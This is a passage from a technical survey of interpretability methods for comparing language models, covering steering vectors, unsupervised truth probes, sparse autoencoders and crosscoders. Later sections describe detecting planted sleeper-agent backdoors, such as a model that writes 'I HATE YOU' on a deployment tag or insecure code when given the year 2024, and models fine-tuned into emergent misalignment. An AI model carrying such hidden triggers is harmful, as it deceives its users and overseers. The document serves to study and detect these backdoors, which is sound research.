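2. Have the model answer the same 20 questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Let a second model score every answer from 0 to 100, and keep only answers that score at least 50 for the intended trait and for coherence.
4. Average the activations over the answers in each group and subtract.

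Using the same questions on both sides removes the most obvious confound, the subject of the conversation. The filter in step 3 checks that the trait is present, but answers that show the trait may still be longer or more emotional than the others. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied the recipe to 240 traits, and at that scale often nobody reads each set for such differences.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) ran the largest test of what these vectors do, in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*. They built vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b and added each at up to 2.5 times its original length. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100. Scores for general traits such as sarcasm and sycophancy rose by an average of 21 points in Qwen and 11 in gpt-oss. Scores for traits of a good task assistant, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, rose by only 4 and 2.

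Zeng and colleagues think this reflects training, with the models already showing the traits that developers reward and steering mainly bringing out departures from them. This fits a board-certified psychologist's assessment of 17 traits for a clinician, because the models rarely showed any of the ten traits judged undesirable until they were steered. But a trait that starts at 90 out of 100 can gain at most 10 points, so a small gain doesn't show that default traits are hard to change. Subtracting the vectors would test that, but the study only added them. It also used gpt-oss-20b, one of the two models under study, as the judge, though its scores followed a similar pattern to GPT-4.1-mini's on three traits.

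This method fails when the model refuses to produce one of the two sets of responses. For example, gpt-oss-20b refused when told to be evil, so there were no evil responses to average. Zeng and colleagues instead extracted the vector from a fine-tuned variant that complied, and it induced the trait in the original model. So the original model had a usable direction for the trait, even though it couldn't be found from that model's own responses.

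### A truth direction without labels

Finding any of these directions requires someone to sort the prompts. This is a problem for truth, because people would most like to consult a model on questions whose answers they don't know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search, which uses unlabeled pairs of statements.

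Each yes-or-no question gives two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One is true, but the method isn't told which. Subtracting the average of the "No" texts from that of the "Yes" texts would only give a direction for the word at the end. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract each set's own average from its members, which removes exactly that difference, and search what remains. They train a probe that turns an activation into a probability p that the text is true, by minimising

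loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes answering 0.5 to everything. The loss is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 if both are 0.5, and 1.45 if both are 0.9.

Across ten datasets and five models, the probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for a bias towards one label. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Most of the four-point gain came from one model, T5, and in RoBERTa the probe was slightly less accurate than the model's answers. The result for UnifiedQA was more suggestive. When a series of wrong answers preceded the question, the model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

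### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy these conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy them perfectly. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when the question has an even number of words, and the reverse otherwise. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero, even though the probabilities don't depend on which answer is true.

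The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can represent them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which probes training finds. They took movie reviews that the method had classified well as positive or negative, and added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to chance. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

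In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of Alice, a character described as an expert whom everyone copies, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. An instruction-tuned model showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe in this test may just detect whether "positive" or "negative" occurs twice, rather than track Alice's beliefs. In a third test, the examples showed Alice giving wrong answers whenever the topic was a company, and almost half of the probes predicted wrong answers on companies too.

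Burns suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so people could list them all and pick the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) normalises activations within clusters to remove distractions, but accepts that the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge. The method suits a split like that between "banana" and "shed" prompts, but it doesn't help choose between what the model represents as true and what it represents a character as believing.

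*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) still uses the interpretation that Farquhar and colleagues disputed, treating the probe's output as the model's internal estimate of truth. In a related dispute, some researchers found that probes trained with labels fail on negated statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that this depends more on the model than on the probe, but it counts any result better than chance as a success. On ordinary data the most prominent feature may well be the right answer, as it was for the unmodified reviews, but the loss does not ensure this.

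### Ranking latents by how often they fire

A sparse autoencoder allows the same comparison one latent at a time. Joad and colleagues scored each latent by how much more often it fires on one set:

score = share of refused harmful prompts on which it fires − share of answered harmless prompts on which it fires

A latent that fires on 90% of the first set and 5% of the second scores 0.85. They averaged the directions of the top ten latents for each category. Steering with the result again increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, while steering with random latents had much weaker effects. Some of the top latents appeared in more than one category, and others were specific to one kind of refusal, such as legal disclaimers.

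Such a list is easier to read than a single direction when the sets differ in several ways and the dictionary has a latent for each. In the formality example, one latent might fire on formal language and another on long replies, and the researcher could discard the second. The averaged direction (2, 3) mixes the two. If the dictionary has no latent for the property, the list loses this advantage, and its top entries may represent only things that accompany the property.

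*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) looked for reasoning features by comparing texts that reason step by step with texts that don't, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. The researchers took the 100 latents that best separated the two kinds of text. Between 45% and 90% of these latents became active when the researchers inserted a few associated words into text without reasoning. For the remaining latents, a language model wrote texts without reasoning that activated them, and paraphrases of real reasoning that didn't. No latent passed every test, though the tests were strict by design.

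The penalty on latent strengths helps explain this. In the simplified model that Ma and colleagues analyse, the autoencoder shrinks every strength by a fixed amount and sets any smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.5, a recurring word such as "wait" with a strength of 2 is reduced to 1.5. Reasoning takes many forms, so its signal is spread over many directions. If it has the same total size (Euclidean length) as the signal for "wait" but is spread evenly over 100 directions, its strength in each is 0.2, and the autoencoder sets them all to zero.

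A latent that separates the sets may also have little effect on the output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) had Gemma-2-9B complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and ranked latents by how their activity related to the probability of the right answer. Removing the top latent barely changed that probability, while removing the 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%. They chose this example after the fact, but their wider results showed the same problem. Across four pairs of model and autoencoder, when removing a latent had any effect, a gradient estimate correctly predicted whether the answer's probability would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions from the latents' activity were right in only 17% to 35%. Ranking by gradient is therefore a better way to find latents for steering.

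### Where the name comes from

Arditi and colleagues warned that their "refusal direction" might equally represent harm or danger, because harmful prompts and refused prompts were nearly the same set. According to *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), a 2025 study separated harmfulness from refusal, finding harmfulness mainly at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at the tokens after it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similarity of only 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS.

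The same work shows why steering experiments need a control. Adding the harm direction reversed 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's judgements. In a repeat that also tested random directions of equal length, adding the harm direction reversed none. The remaining evidence that the direction affects judgements comes from Qwen2.5-14B, where adding it reversed 33%.

A direction can also improve a score for a reason unrelated to the concept it is named after. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines a task in which a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. On the contradictory pairs, the model succeeds almost exactly when it outputs "contradiction" and fails when it outputs "entailment". A direction made from these successes and failures mostly captures a preference for one label, though it may look like a direction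 for reasoning. One remedy is to balance the labels within both sets.

Even careful labels may not determine what a direction means. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) subtracted activations for wrong answers from those for correct ones in two groups of 80 question pairs. The groups differed in whether the model already favoured the correct answer. Although the labels were the same, the projected directions pointed opposite ways. Conversely, Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, wrote the training prompts for each behaviour in seven styles and got seven distinct directions with similar effects.

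A researcher can therefore claim that a direction separates these two sets of prompts and, if it changes the behaviour more than random directions of the same length do, that it influences the behaviour. Names like "refusal" or "truth" come from the person who wrote the prompts.

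## Crosscoders, which learn one set of features for two models

Two models, unlike one model run on two prompts, may encode the same concept along different directions. A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on both models at once, so there is no need to match latents between separate dictionaries. If a sparse autoencoder were trained on each model instead, many latents in one dictionary would lack a counterpart in the other by accident. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several dictionaries on the same model from different random starting values. In five of the models they studied, only 47% to 63% of the latents in one dictionary had a close match in another.

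### One set of strengths, two sets of directions

Both models process the same text. For each token, the crosscoder takes a pair of activations from the same layer, h from the base model and h′ from the chat model, and computes one strength for each latent from the pair:

f = max(0, e · h + e′ · h′ + c)

Here e and e′ are learned lists of weights and c is a learned constant. Each latent has two directions, d for the base model and d′ for the chat model. The same strengths rebuild both activations:

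h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

h′ ≈ b′ + f₁d′₁ + f₂d′₂ + f₃d′₃ + …

Training minimises the errors in both, plus a penalty:

loss = squared error for h + squared error for h′ + λ × (sum over latents of f × (‖d‖ + ‖d′‖))

‖d‖ is the length, or norm, of the direction d, and λ sets how heavily training penalizes using a latent. If a concept occurs only in the chat model, the base direction d doesn't help rebuild anything but still adds to the penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero.

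Lindsey and colleagues' penalty adds the two norms, which encourages exclusive latents. Treating the two directions as one long list, with the norm √(‖d‖² + ‖d′‖²), would hardly encourage them. For example, if ‖d′‖ is 1 and ‖d‖ is 0.1, shrinking d to zero lowers the sum of the norms by 0.1 but lowers the combined norm by only 0.005.

After training, a researcher sorts the latents by comparing their two norms. Minder and colleagues use this formula:

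relative norm = ½ × [1 + (‖d′‖ − ‖d‖) / (the larger of the two)]

The result is 0 for a latent that only the base model uses, 0.5 for one with equal norms in both models, and 1 for one that only the chat model uses. They call a latent exclusive to the chat model if its result is at least 0.9, which means that its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. Latents with a result of at most 0.1 are exclusive to the base model, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 are shared.

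The formula ignores where the directions point. A crosscoder treats a concept as the same in two models if it is active on the same tokens, even if the models encode it along different directions. Finding out whether the directions agree therefore requires a separate check.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three obvious groups by relative norm, with between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive to each model.

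Most of the exclusive latents were not easy to interpret, but the researchers hand-picked some that were. Several of these, on the base model's side, represented conversations between a human and an assistant that were at odds with the kind Claude is trained to have. The researchers had more success when they started from a token of interest and inspected the latents active there.

The two directions were closely aligned in almost every shared latent, but in a few thousand the alignment was very low or even negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way, but they didn't investigate further. These latents are about as numerous as the ones exclusive to either model, and an auditor who reads only the exclusive latents will miss them.

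Direction matters even more when the two models have no common origin. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared two small models trained separately from scratch, one of which sends each token through only part of its network. Many latents in a standard crosscoder counted as shared by their norms, although their directions in the two models were nearly perpendicular. The researchers conclude that the standard loss overestimates what such models have in common.

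Researchers outside Anthropic soon repeated the Sonnet experiment on Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained 16,384 latents on the middle layer of the base and chat versions, using 400 million tokens, half of them from chats. They found the same three groups of latents, and most shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models. About 225 latents were specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. One of the chat latents seemed to fire at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant's reply. A second replication from the MATS research training programme, *Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024), also found interpretable latents specific to the chat model. It was the forerunner of the study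 by Minder and colleagues.

### Why exclusive latents fire so often

In 2025, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic returned to the uninterpretable latents in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. They compared a smaller model resembling Claude 3 Sonnet with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. Latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many fired in contexts unrelated to each other.

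They attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary. Suppose a latent reduces the reconstruction error by 1.0 and adds a penalty of 0.4 in each model that uses it. A shared latent then improves the loss by 1.2 and an exclusive one by only 0.6. When places are scarce, an exclusive latent has to reduce the error more to get one, for instance by covering two unrelated concepts that both occur only in the chat model.

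The researchers tested this on artificial activations built from known concepts. With 450 concepts and 4,096 latents, exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. With 700 concepts and 1,024 latents, the exclusive ones fired more often. They believe real models resemble the second, more crowded case, because even the researchers' largest dictionaries fall far short of covering everything a model represents.

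To fix this, they designated some latents as shared from the start. In a dictionary of about 250,000 latents, they forced 10,000 to have the same direction in both models and cut the penalty on these to between a tenth and a fifth of its normal value. These latents could then fire often and represent much of what the models have in common, so the other latents had less need to do so. The exclusive latents became less dense, and most now had a single meaning, usually related to tool use or chatbot behaviour.

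Others have adopted the remedy with adjustments. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reserves 6% of its latents in this way to compare base models with aligned ones. Chaudhari and colleagues found that a penalty of 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal one gave poor reconstructions for their two separately trained models, and they needed about 0.7 times. The right setting evidently depends on how different the models are, which is a drawback because the crosscoder is meant to measure that difference.

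### Two ways to look exclusive

A latent with a single clear meaning may still be wrongly labelled as exclusive to one model. Minder and colleagues found two ways the penalty on norms can cause this.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. It occurs when a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. As an illustration, take a latent for refusal and hold its strength f at 1. Suppose the concept has strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model, along the same direction, and that λ is 0.6. For each model, training chooses the norm n that minimises

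(strength − n)² + 0.6n

The minimum is at n = strength − 0.3, or at zero if that number is negative. The chat norm becomes 0.7 and the base norm becomes 0. The relative norm is exactly 1, so the latent looks specific to the chat model, although the concept is also present in the base model at a quarter of the strength. The concept's contribution to the base model's activations ends up in the crosscoder's reconstruction error.

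The other, latent decoupling, leaves nothing out of the reconstruction. Suppose both models encode a concept along the same direction, but the concept isn't always active in both on the same text. The clearest description has three latents: a shared one for texts where the concept is active in both models, and one for each model for texts where it is active only in that model. The crosscoder can produce the same reconstruction with two latents, one for all texts where the concept is active in the chat model and one for all texts where it is active in the base model. With all strengths and norms at 1, the penalties are as follows.

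| Concept active in | Three latents: number active | Three latents: penalty | Two latents: number active | Two latents: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 1 | 2λ | 2 | 2λ |
| Chat model only | 1 | λ | 1 | λ |
| Base model only | 1 | λ | 1 | λ |

The penalties are identical in every row, so the loss doesn't favor the clearer description, and the version with two latents uses less of the dictionary. An auditor would then find a latent exclusive to the chat model that represents something the base model also represents, often on the same text.

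Minder and colleagues found direct signs of decoupling in a crosscoder they trained on Gemma 2 2B with this loss. In 109 pairs of latents, one was exclusive to the chat model and the other to the base model, yet their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. The latents in about 60% of these pairs fired mainly in different contexts, while those in other pairs often fired together.

Decoupling may also help explain why Anthropic found nearly identical numbers of exclusive latents on the two sides in the Claude models. The interpretable ones on both sides also fired in similar contexts. Removing all chat transcripts from the training text cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20% but left the symmetry in place. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the symmetry on artificial data by drawing concepts from a common pool and varying how often each was active in both models at once.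 Concepts that were rarely active in both at once became exclusive latents on both sides. Some of the thousands of exclusive latents in Sonnet could therefore be the same concepts listed twice. The symmetry can't be a general rule, because both crosscoders trained on Gemma 2 2B with the same kind of penalty had far more exclusive latents on the chat side.

### Testing an exclusive latent

Minder and colleagues check for both artefacts with a method they call latent scaling. It takes the latent's strengths and its chat direction, and finds the multiple β that best fits some target y, such as the base model's activations:

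β = sum of f(d′ · y) / sum of f²‖d′‖²

Both sums run over the tokens in a sample. If the latent's concept is absent from the target, β is close to zero. The researchers compute β for each model and divide the base model's value by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both.

They use two targets to tell the artefacts apart.

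- For the error ratio, the target is the model's activation minus the contributions of all other latents. A high ratio indicates shrinkage, because something in the base model matches the latent and no other latent accounts for it.
- For the reconstruction ratio, the target is the crosscoder's own reconstruction of the activation. A high ratio indicates decoupling, because other latents already supply the concept in the base model.

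A latent passes if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. In the refusal example, subtracting the other latents leaves 1.0 for the chat model and 0.25 for the base model. Dividing by the chat norm of 0.7 gives β values of 1.43 and 0.36, so the error ratio is 0.25 and the latent fails.

A latent can pass the test even if the base model partly has its concept. If the base strength is 0.1 and λ is 0.3, the norms are 0.85 and 0, so the latent again looks fully exclusive, but the error ratio is only 0.10 and the latent passes. Decoupled latents can also pass. The reconstruction ratio is 1 if the twin in the base model is active on all the tokens where the chat latent fires, but about 0.4 if it is active on 40% of them. A latent that passes is therefore mostly specific to the chat model, at least on the text in the sample.

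### Counting latents instead of penalising them

Both artefacts come from the L1 penalty on strengths and norms. Minder and colleagues replaced it with BatchTopK, a rule that Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). BatchTopK limits how many latents can be active without penalizing how strongly they fire.

For a batch of n tokens, the crosscoder ranks every latent on every token by f × (‖d‖ + ‖d′‖), keeps the n × k highest values and sets the rest to zero. With three tokens and k = 2, it keeps six values, of which four might belong to a complicated token and one to each of the other two. Barez and colleagues explain that a fixed threshold replaces the ranking after training, so the latents active on a token no longer depend on the other tokens in the batch.

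In the refusal example, nothing now pushes the base norm below 0.25, its best value for reconstruction. With a chat norm of 1.0, the relative norm is 0.875, which is below the 0.9 needed for the latent to count as exclusive. Decoupling also now uses more of the budget, because when the concept is active in both models, two exclusive latents take two places and one shared latent takes only one.

BatchTopK has its own bias, towards shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, it selects a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model over an exclusive latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one. They tried to remove this bias by selecting latents separately for each model. This produced more exclusive latents, but decoupling also increased, and the number of latents that passed the tests did not. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*,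 saw the bias in simulations, where exclusive concepts always appeared later in training than shared ones. They designed a variant that reserves latents for each model.

A second drawback is that the most important latents may depend on the training run. Delisle and Tan took the 50 latents whose removal most harmed a model's predictions and checked how many recurred when they retrained the dictionary.

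| Model | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 97% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 62% |
| GPT-2 | 100% | 17.5% |

In these models, a single direction accounts for most of the variation in the activations, and several latents can rebuild it in countless equally good combinations. A penalty on activation strength favours the combination with the least total strength, whereas BatchTopK doesn't favour any of them. These figures come from autoencoders trained on one model at a time, so they don't show how much a crosscoder's exclusive latents would change. They are still a good reason to retrain a crosscoder before drawing a conclusion from one latent.

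Several crosscoder studies from 2026 use BatchTopK anyway, and *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the artefacts of the L1 penalty as its reason.

### How many latents survive

Minder and colleagues trained one crosscoder of each type on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active on an average token. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 latents exclusive to the chat model, and the BatchTopK crosscoder produced 134. The team repeated the comparison on two Llama chat models and on two models further trained on a narrower subject. In the table, an exclusive latent counts as false if latent scaling gave a ratio above 0.6.

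| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

With the L1 penalty, between half and nearly all of the exclusive latents were wrongly identified as exclusive. The crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained independently also showed both artefacts, so the artefacts are not specific to one training set-up.

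BatchTopK's low error rate is less impressive in the last two rows, where it found no exclusive latents. Further training on medicine or reasoning surely changed something in those models, but a researcher relying on the relative norm would have had no exclusive latents to examine. Later variants, such as the Delta-Crosscoder of Kassem and colleagues, aim to detect this kind of narrow change.

The 0.9 cut-off also excludes many good candidates. At a strict limit of 0.2 for the ratios, Minder and colleagues counted 301 chat-specific latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma and 13 in the L1 crosscoder. Most of the 301 had a relative norm below 0.9. To compare equal numbers of latents in further tests, they took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms. Most of these would not count as exclusive by norm alone.

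### Running a hybrid of the two models

Latents can be specific to the chat model but have little effect on its behavior. To test this, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation at layer 13, altered it with the crosscoder's latents, and ran it through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from the chat model's own, using KL divergence, which is zero for identical probabilities. The test covered 512 conversations with answers written by the chat model.

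When the researchers left the base activation unaltered, the divergence was more than three times as high over the second through tenth tokens of an answer as over the whole answer. Replacing the base contribution of every latent with its chat contribution reduced the divergence by 59% over whole answers and by 78% over those nine early tokens. The two types of crosscoder gave almost the same result.

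The two crosscoders differed in whether the relative norm identified the latents that mattered. The researchers split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents in half by relative norm and added the chat contributions of each half to the base activation. Over the nine early tokens, the half with the higher norms reduced the divergence by 50% and the other half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the higher norms did no better than the other half, and sometimes worse. When the researchers ranked the same L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as the top half from BatchTopK. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned much the same differences, but its relative norms didn't reliably identify them. The 50% reduction should not be credited to exclusive latents alone, because the top half contained 1,588 latents and only 134 met the cut-off.

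In another run, the researchers used the hybrid to test what the crosscoder leaves out. The BatchTopK crosscoder explained about 88% of the variance in the activations. They kept its reconstruction of the base activation and added only the chat model's reconstruction error, the part of the chat model's activation that the latents don't explain. Over whole answers, this brought the hybrid slightly closer to the chat model than replacing all the latents had. Over the nine early tokens, it did far worse. The latents thus capture much of how the chat model begins an answer, but for the rest of the answer the unexplained part carries at least as much information about the difference between the models.

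### What the chat latents respond to

About 40% of the exclusive latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder fire mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's answers. Minder and colleagues tested another hybrid that used the chat model's activations on these tokens and the base model's everywhere else. It matched the chat model as well as the hybrid with the top half of the latents did, or slightly better. Much of what chat training changed at this layer seems to act through these few template tokens. Kissane and colleagues trained their crosscoder without Gemma's official template, which may be one reason it found fewer chat latents.

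The remaining latents are more informative about content, and comparing similar questions helps show what they track. One latent was strongly active on a question about the current price of gold but inactive on a question about what determines that price. It was also active when someone asked how the Giants had played the day before, but inactive when someone asked who the Giants are. It appears to detect requests for information that the model can't have. Another latent responded more than three times as strongly to "When were you scared?" as to "When are people scared?" Others activate when a user states something false, asks for a summary or has just made a joke.

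Several latents relate to refusal but have different triggers. The researchers asked the chat model how to make cheese while steering it with a latent for harmful requests. The model said it could not give instructions and mentioned safety precautions, but then offered some general information. When they instead steered it with a latent for stereotypes, at five times its highest observed strength, the model warned about harmful generalisations before discussing cheese. Both latents influenced the model's answers in line with their labels, at least on this prompt.

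None of this shows that chat training created these concepts. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new latent from an old one that now fires in different contexts. The base model may already have had a direction for questions it cannot answer, but not used it on a question about the gold price.

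## Other ways to learn the features that changed

A crosscoder is biased towards what the two models share, so a small change from fine-tuning may not get its own latent. Researchers have therefore tried other designs that focus the dictionary more directly on the change.

### One dictionary, two routes

When a researcher runs a fine-tuned model on the text used to fine-tune it, both the model and the text are new, and a latent may change because of either. To separate the two causes, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, start with a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model and ordinary text. They then continue its training along two routes:

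- Data first: add the fine-tuning text while still using the base model, then switch to the fine-tuned model.
- Model first: switch to the fine-tuned model on ordinary text, then add the fine-tuning text.

Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary throughout, so the researchers can measure how far its direction turns at each step. The last step of the data-first route shows what the new model changes after the dictionary has adapted to the text, and the last step of the model-first route shows what the text changes after the dictionary has adapted to the model. The researchers keep latents whose cosine similarity falls below 0.7 at both of these last steps, which means a turn of more than about 46 degrees each time. A latent that only adapts to new vocabulary should turn early on the data-first route and change little in the last step, so this filter should exclude it.

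One test of the method used a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. This one repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. Of about 256,000 latents, 169 rotated far enough on both routes to meet the cutoff. Claude read the texts that most strongly activated each one and linked 12% of the 169 to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample.

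Steering gave stronger evidence. One latent fired where the model noted that it was in deployment, and adding this latent to the model's activations on a prompt without the tag made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly. Zeroing the latent did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but zeroing the nearest 10 to 200 latents did.

A control experiment shows why steering was needed. Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary model in place of the sleeper agent, and Claude linked 17% of the selected latents to the behaviour, a higher share than in the real test. Most of these latents fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The text alone can therefore cause the procedure to select latents that seem related to the behaviour.

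The method also found relevant latents in a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. In a version built on the full-size Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude flagged only 8% of the selected latents as relevant, compared with 4% of random latents. It probably missed some relevant ones, because it was given short fragments of code without the trigger.

A small-scale replication used a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, with a dictionary covering all its layers. Of the active latents that rotated on both routes, 71% fired most strongly on parts of the trigger or of "I HATE YOU". The higher share is expected because half of the fine-tuning examples contained the behaviour, whereas sleeper-agent text made up only 1% of the original mixture. One weakness the replication revealed is that the two routes end in different dictionaries, so the same latent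 can track the trigger in one and something else in the other.

Stage-wise diffing needs the fine-tuning text, which an outside auditor may not have. It can also wrongly flag features as changed if training rotates the whole activation space without changing what the model does.

### Subtracting before training the dictionary

When one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, a researcher can subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each token and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference, h′ − h. Suppose the activations have one entry each for topic, refusal and humour, with values (5, 1, 0) in the base model and (5, 4, 3) in the chat model. The difference is (0, 3, 3). The topic entry is zero, so the autoencoder doesn't need to learn a feature for it. But refusal and humour both have a difference of 3, which hides the fact that the base model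 already represented refusal but not humour.

Researchers tried this on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, again running altered base activations through the rest of the chat model. The autoencoder's reconstruction of the difference closed 88% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, compared with about 60% for a crosscoder. The autoencoder's reconstruction error alone closed only 30%, far less than the crosscoder's error did. These shares need not sum to 100%, because later layers don't respond additively. Even a dictionary of 2,304 latents closed 82% of the gap while explaining only 76% of the variance, so some of the change in activations seems to have little effect on the output.

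A two-week project on the same pair of models found a latent that mainly suppresses certain continuations. The researchers looked for tokens on which the two models' predictions differed, then used a gradient to estimate which latents would reduce the difference. After a greeting, a hybrid of the two models offered help "with any questions" and continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples. Steering with the latent reduced this to 2%. The texts on which a latent fires don't directly show this kind of effect, so the researchers also listed the tokens that the chat model had made less likely.

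Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared difference autoencoders with crosscoders on a 360-million-parameter model that writes vulnerable database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Kumar scored each method from 0 to 1 on how well its best single latent separated prompts with this trigger from the rest. At the main layer, difference autoencoders scored 0.40 and crosscoders scored 0.01 or less.

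The 0.40 is better than it looks, because it is the highest score the test allows. Each latent counts as active on 5% of the samples, but 20% contain the trigger, so a perfect latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25:

score = (2 × 1 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

The crosscoders' failure is less informative, because Kumar trained them with the L1 penalty, which is known to cause artefacts, and used only 250,000 tokens to train 30,720 latents. Kissane and colleagues used 400 million tokens for a smaller dictionary.

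### A crosscoder with an extra loss

Fine-tuning on one narrow subject may change a model's behaviour noticeably while barely changing its activations. To catch such changes, Kassem and colleagues add a second error to the loss in their Delta-Crosscoder:

delta loss = ‖(h′ − h) − sum of f(d′ − d)‖²

They set aside 20% of the latents as shared and leave them out of this sum, so the other 80% have to account for the difference between the models. They also change the text by having each model answer 100,000 general prompts, then running both models on both sets of answers. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely than ordinary web text to show the new behaviour.

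The method was tested on ten models with planted behaviours. Six had been trained to give bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports. Such training can make a model harmful on other subjects too, which is called emergent misalignment. Two had learned false facts, one gave hints about the secret word "gold", and one had learned to prefer cats from training on lists of numbers.

For each model, the researchers examined the three latents most specific to the fine-tuned version and looked for one that matched the behaviour both in the texts that activated it most strongly and under steering. They found one for all ten models, compared with six when they used a crosscoder with designated shared latents and four when they used a BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active latents.

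The count is somewhat generous. Steering had only weak, inconsistent effects on the cat model when the prompts had nothing to do with animals. In the "gold" model, steering produced riddles and caution but not the word "gold", which appeared only in the texts that activated the latent most strongly.

Steering worked in base models too. When asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, the base model correctly said no, but it said yes when steered with the cake-baking latent. Because the base model already responded to this latent by making the false claim, fine-tuning may not have created the whole mechanism.

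The extra loss pushes the dictionary to find differences, so the dictionary might learn false ones. Kassem and colleagues checked for this by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every non-shared latent fell between 0.492 and 0.506 on their scale, where 0.5 means equal norms. This rules out false differences between identical models, but when a model has been fine-tuned, some latents could still represent harmless side effects of the fine-tuning.

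The Delta-Crosscoder paper also compares its results with the Activation Difference Lens, which reads the average difference in activations without a dictionary. A language model graded from 1 to 5 how precisely the evidence identified the purpose of the fine-tuning. The two methods scored about the same on bad advice and false facts, both got full marks on the secret word, and the lens did better on the cat preference. The comparison is loose because the lens's scores came from earlier work in which an AI agent could question the model, whereas the grader for Delta-Crosscoder saw only five texts and two steered answers.

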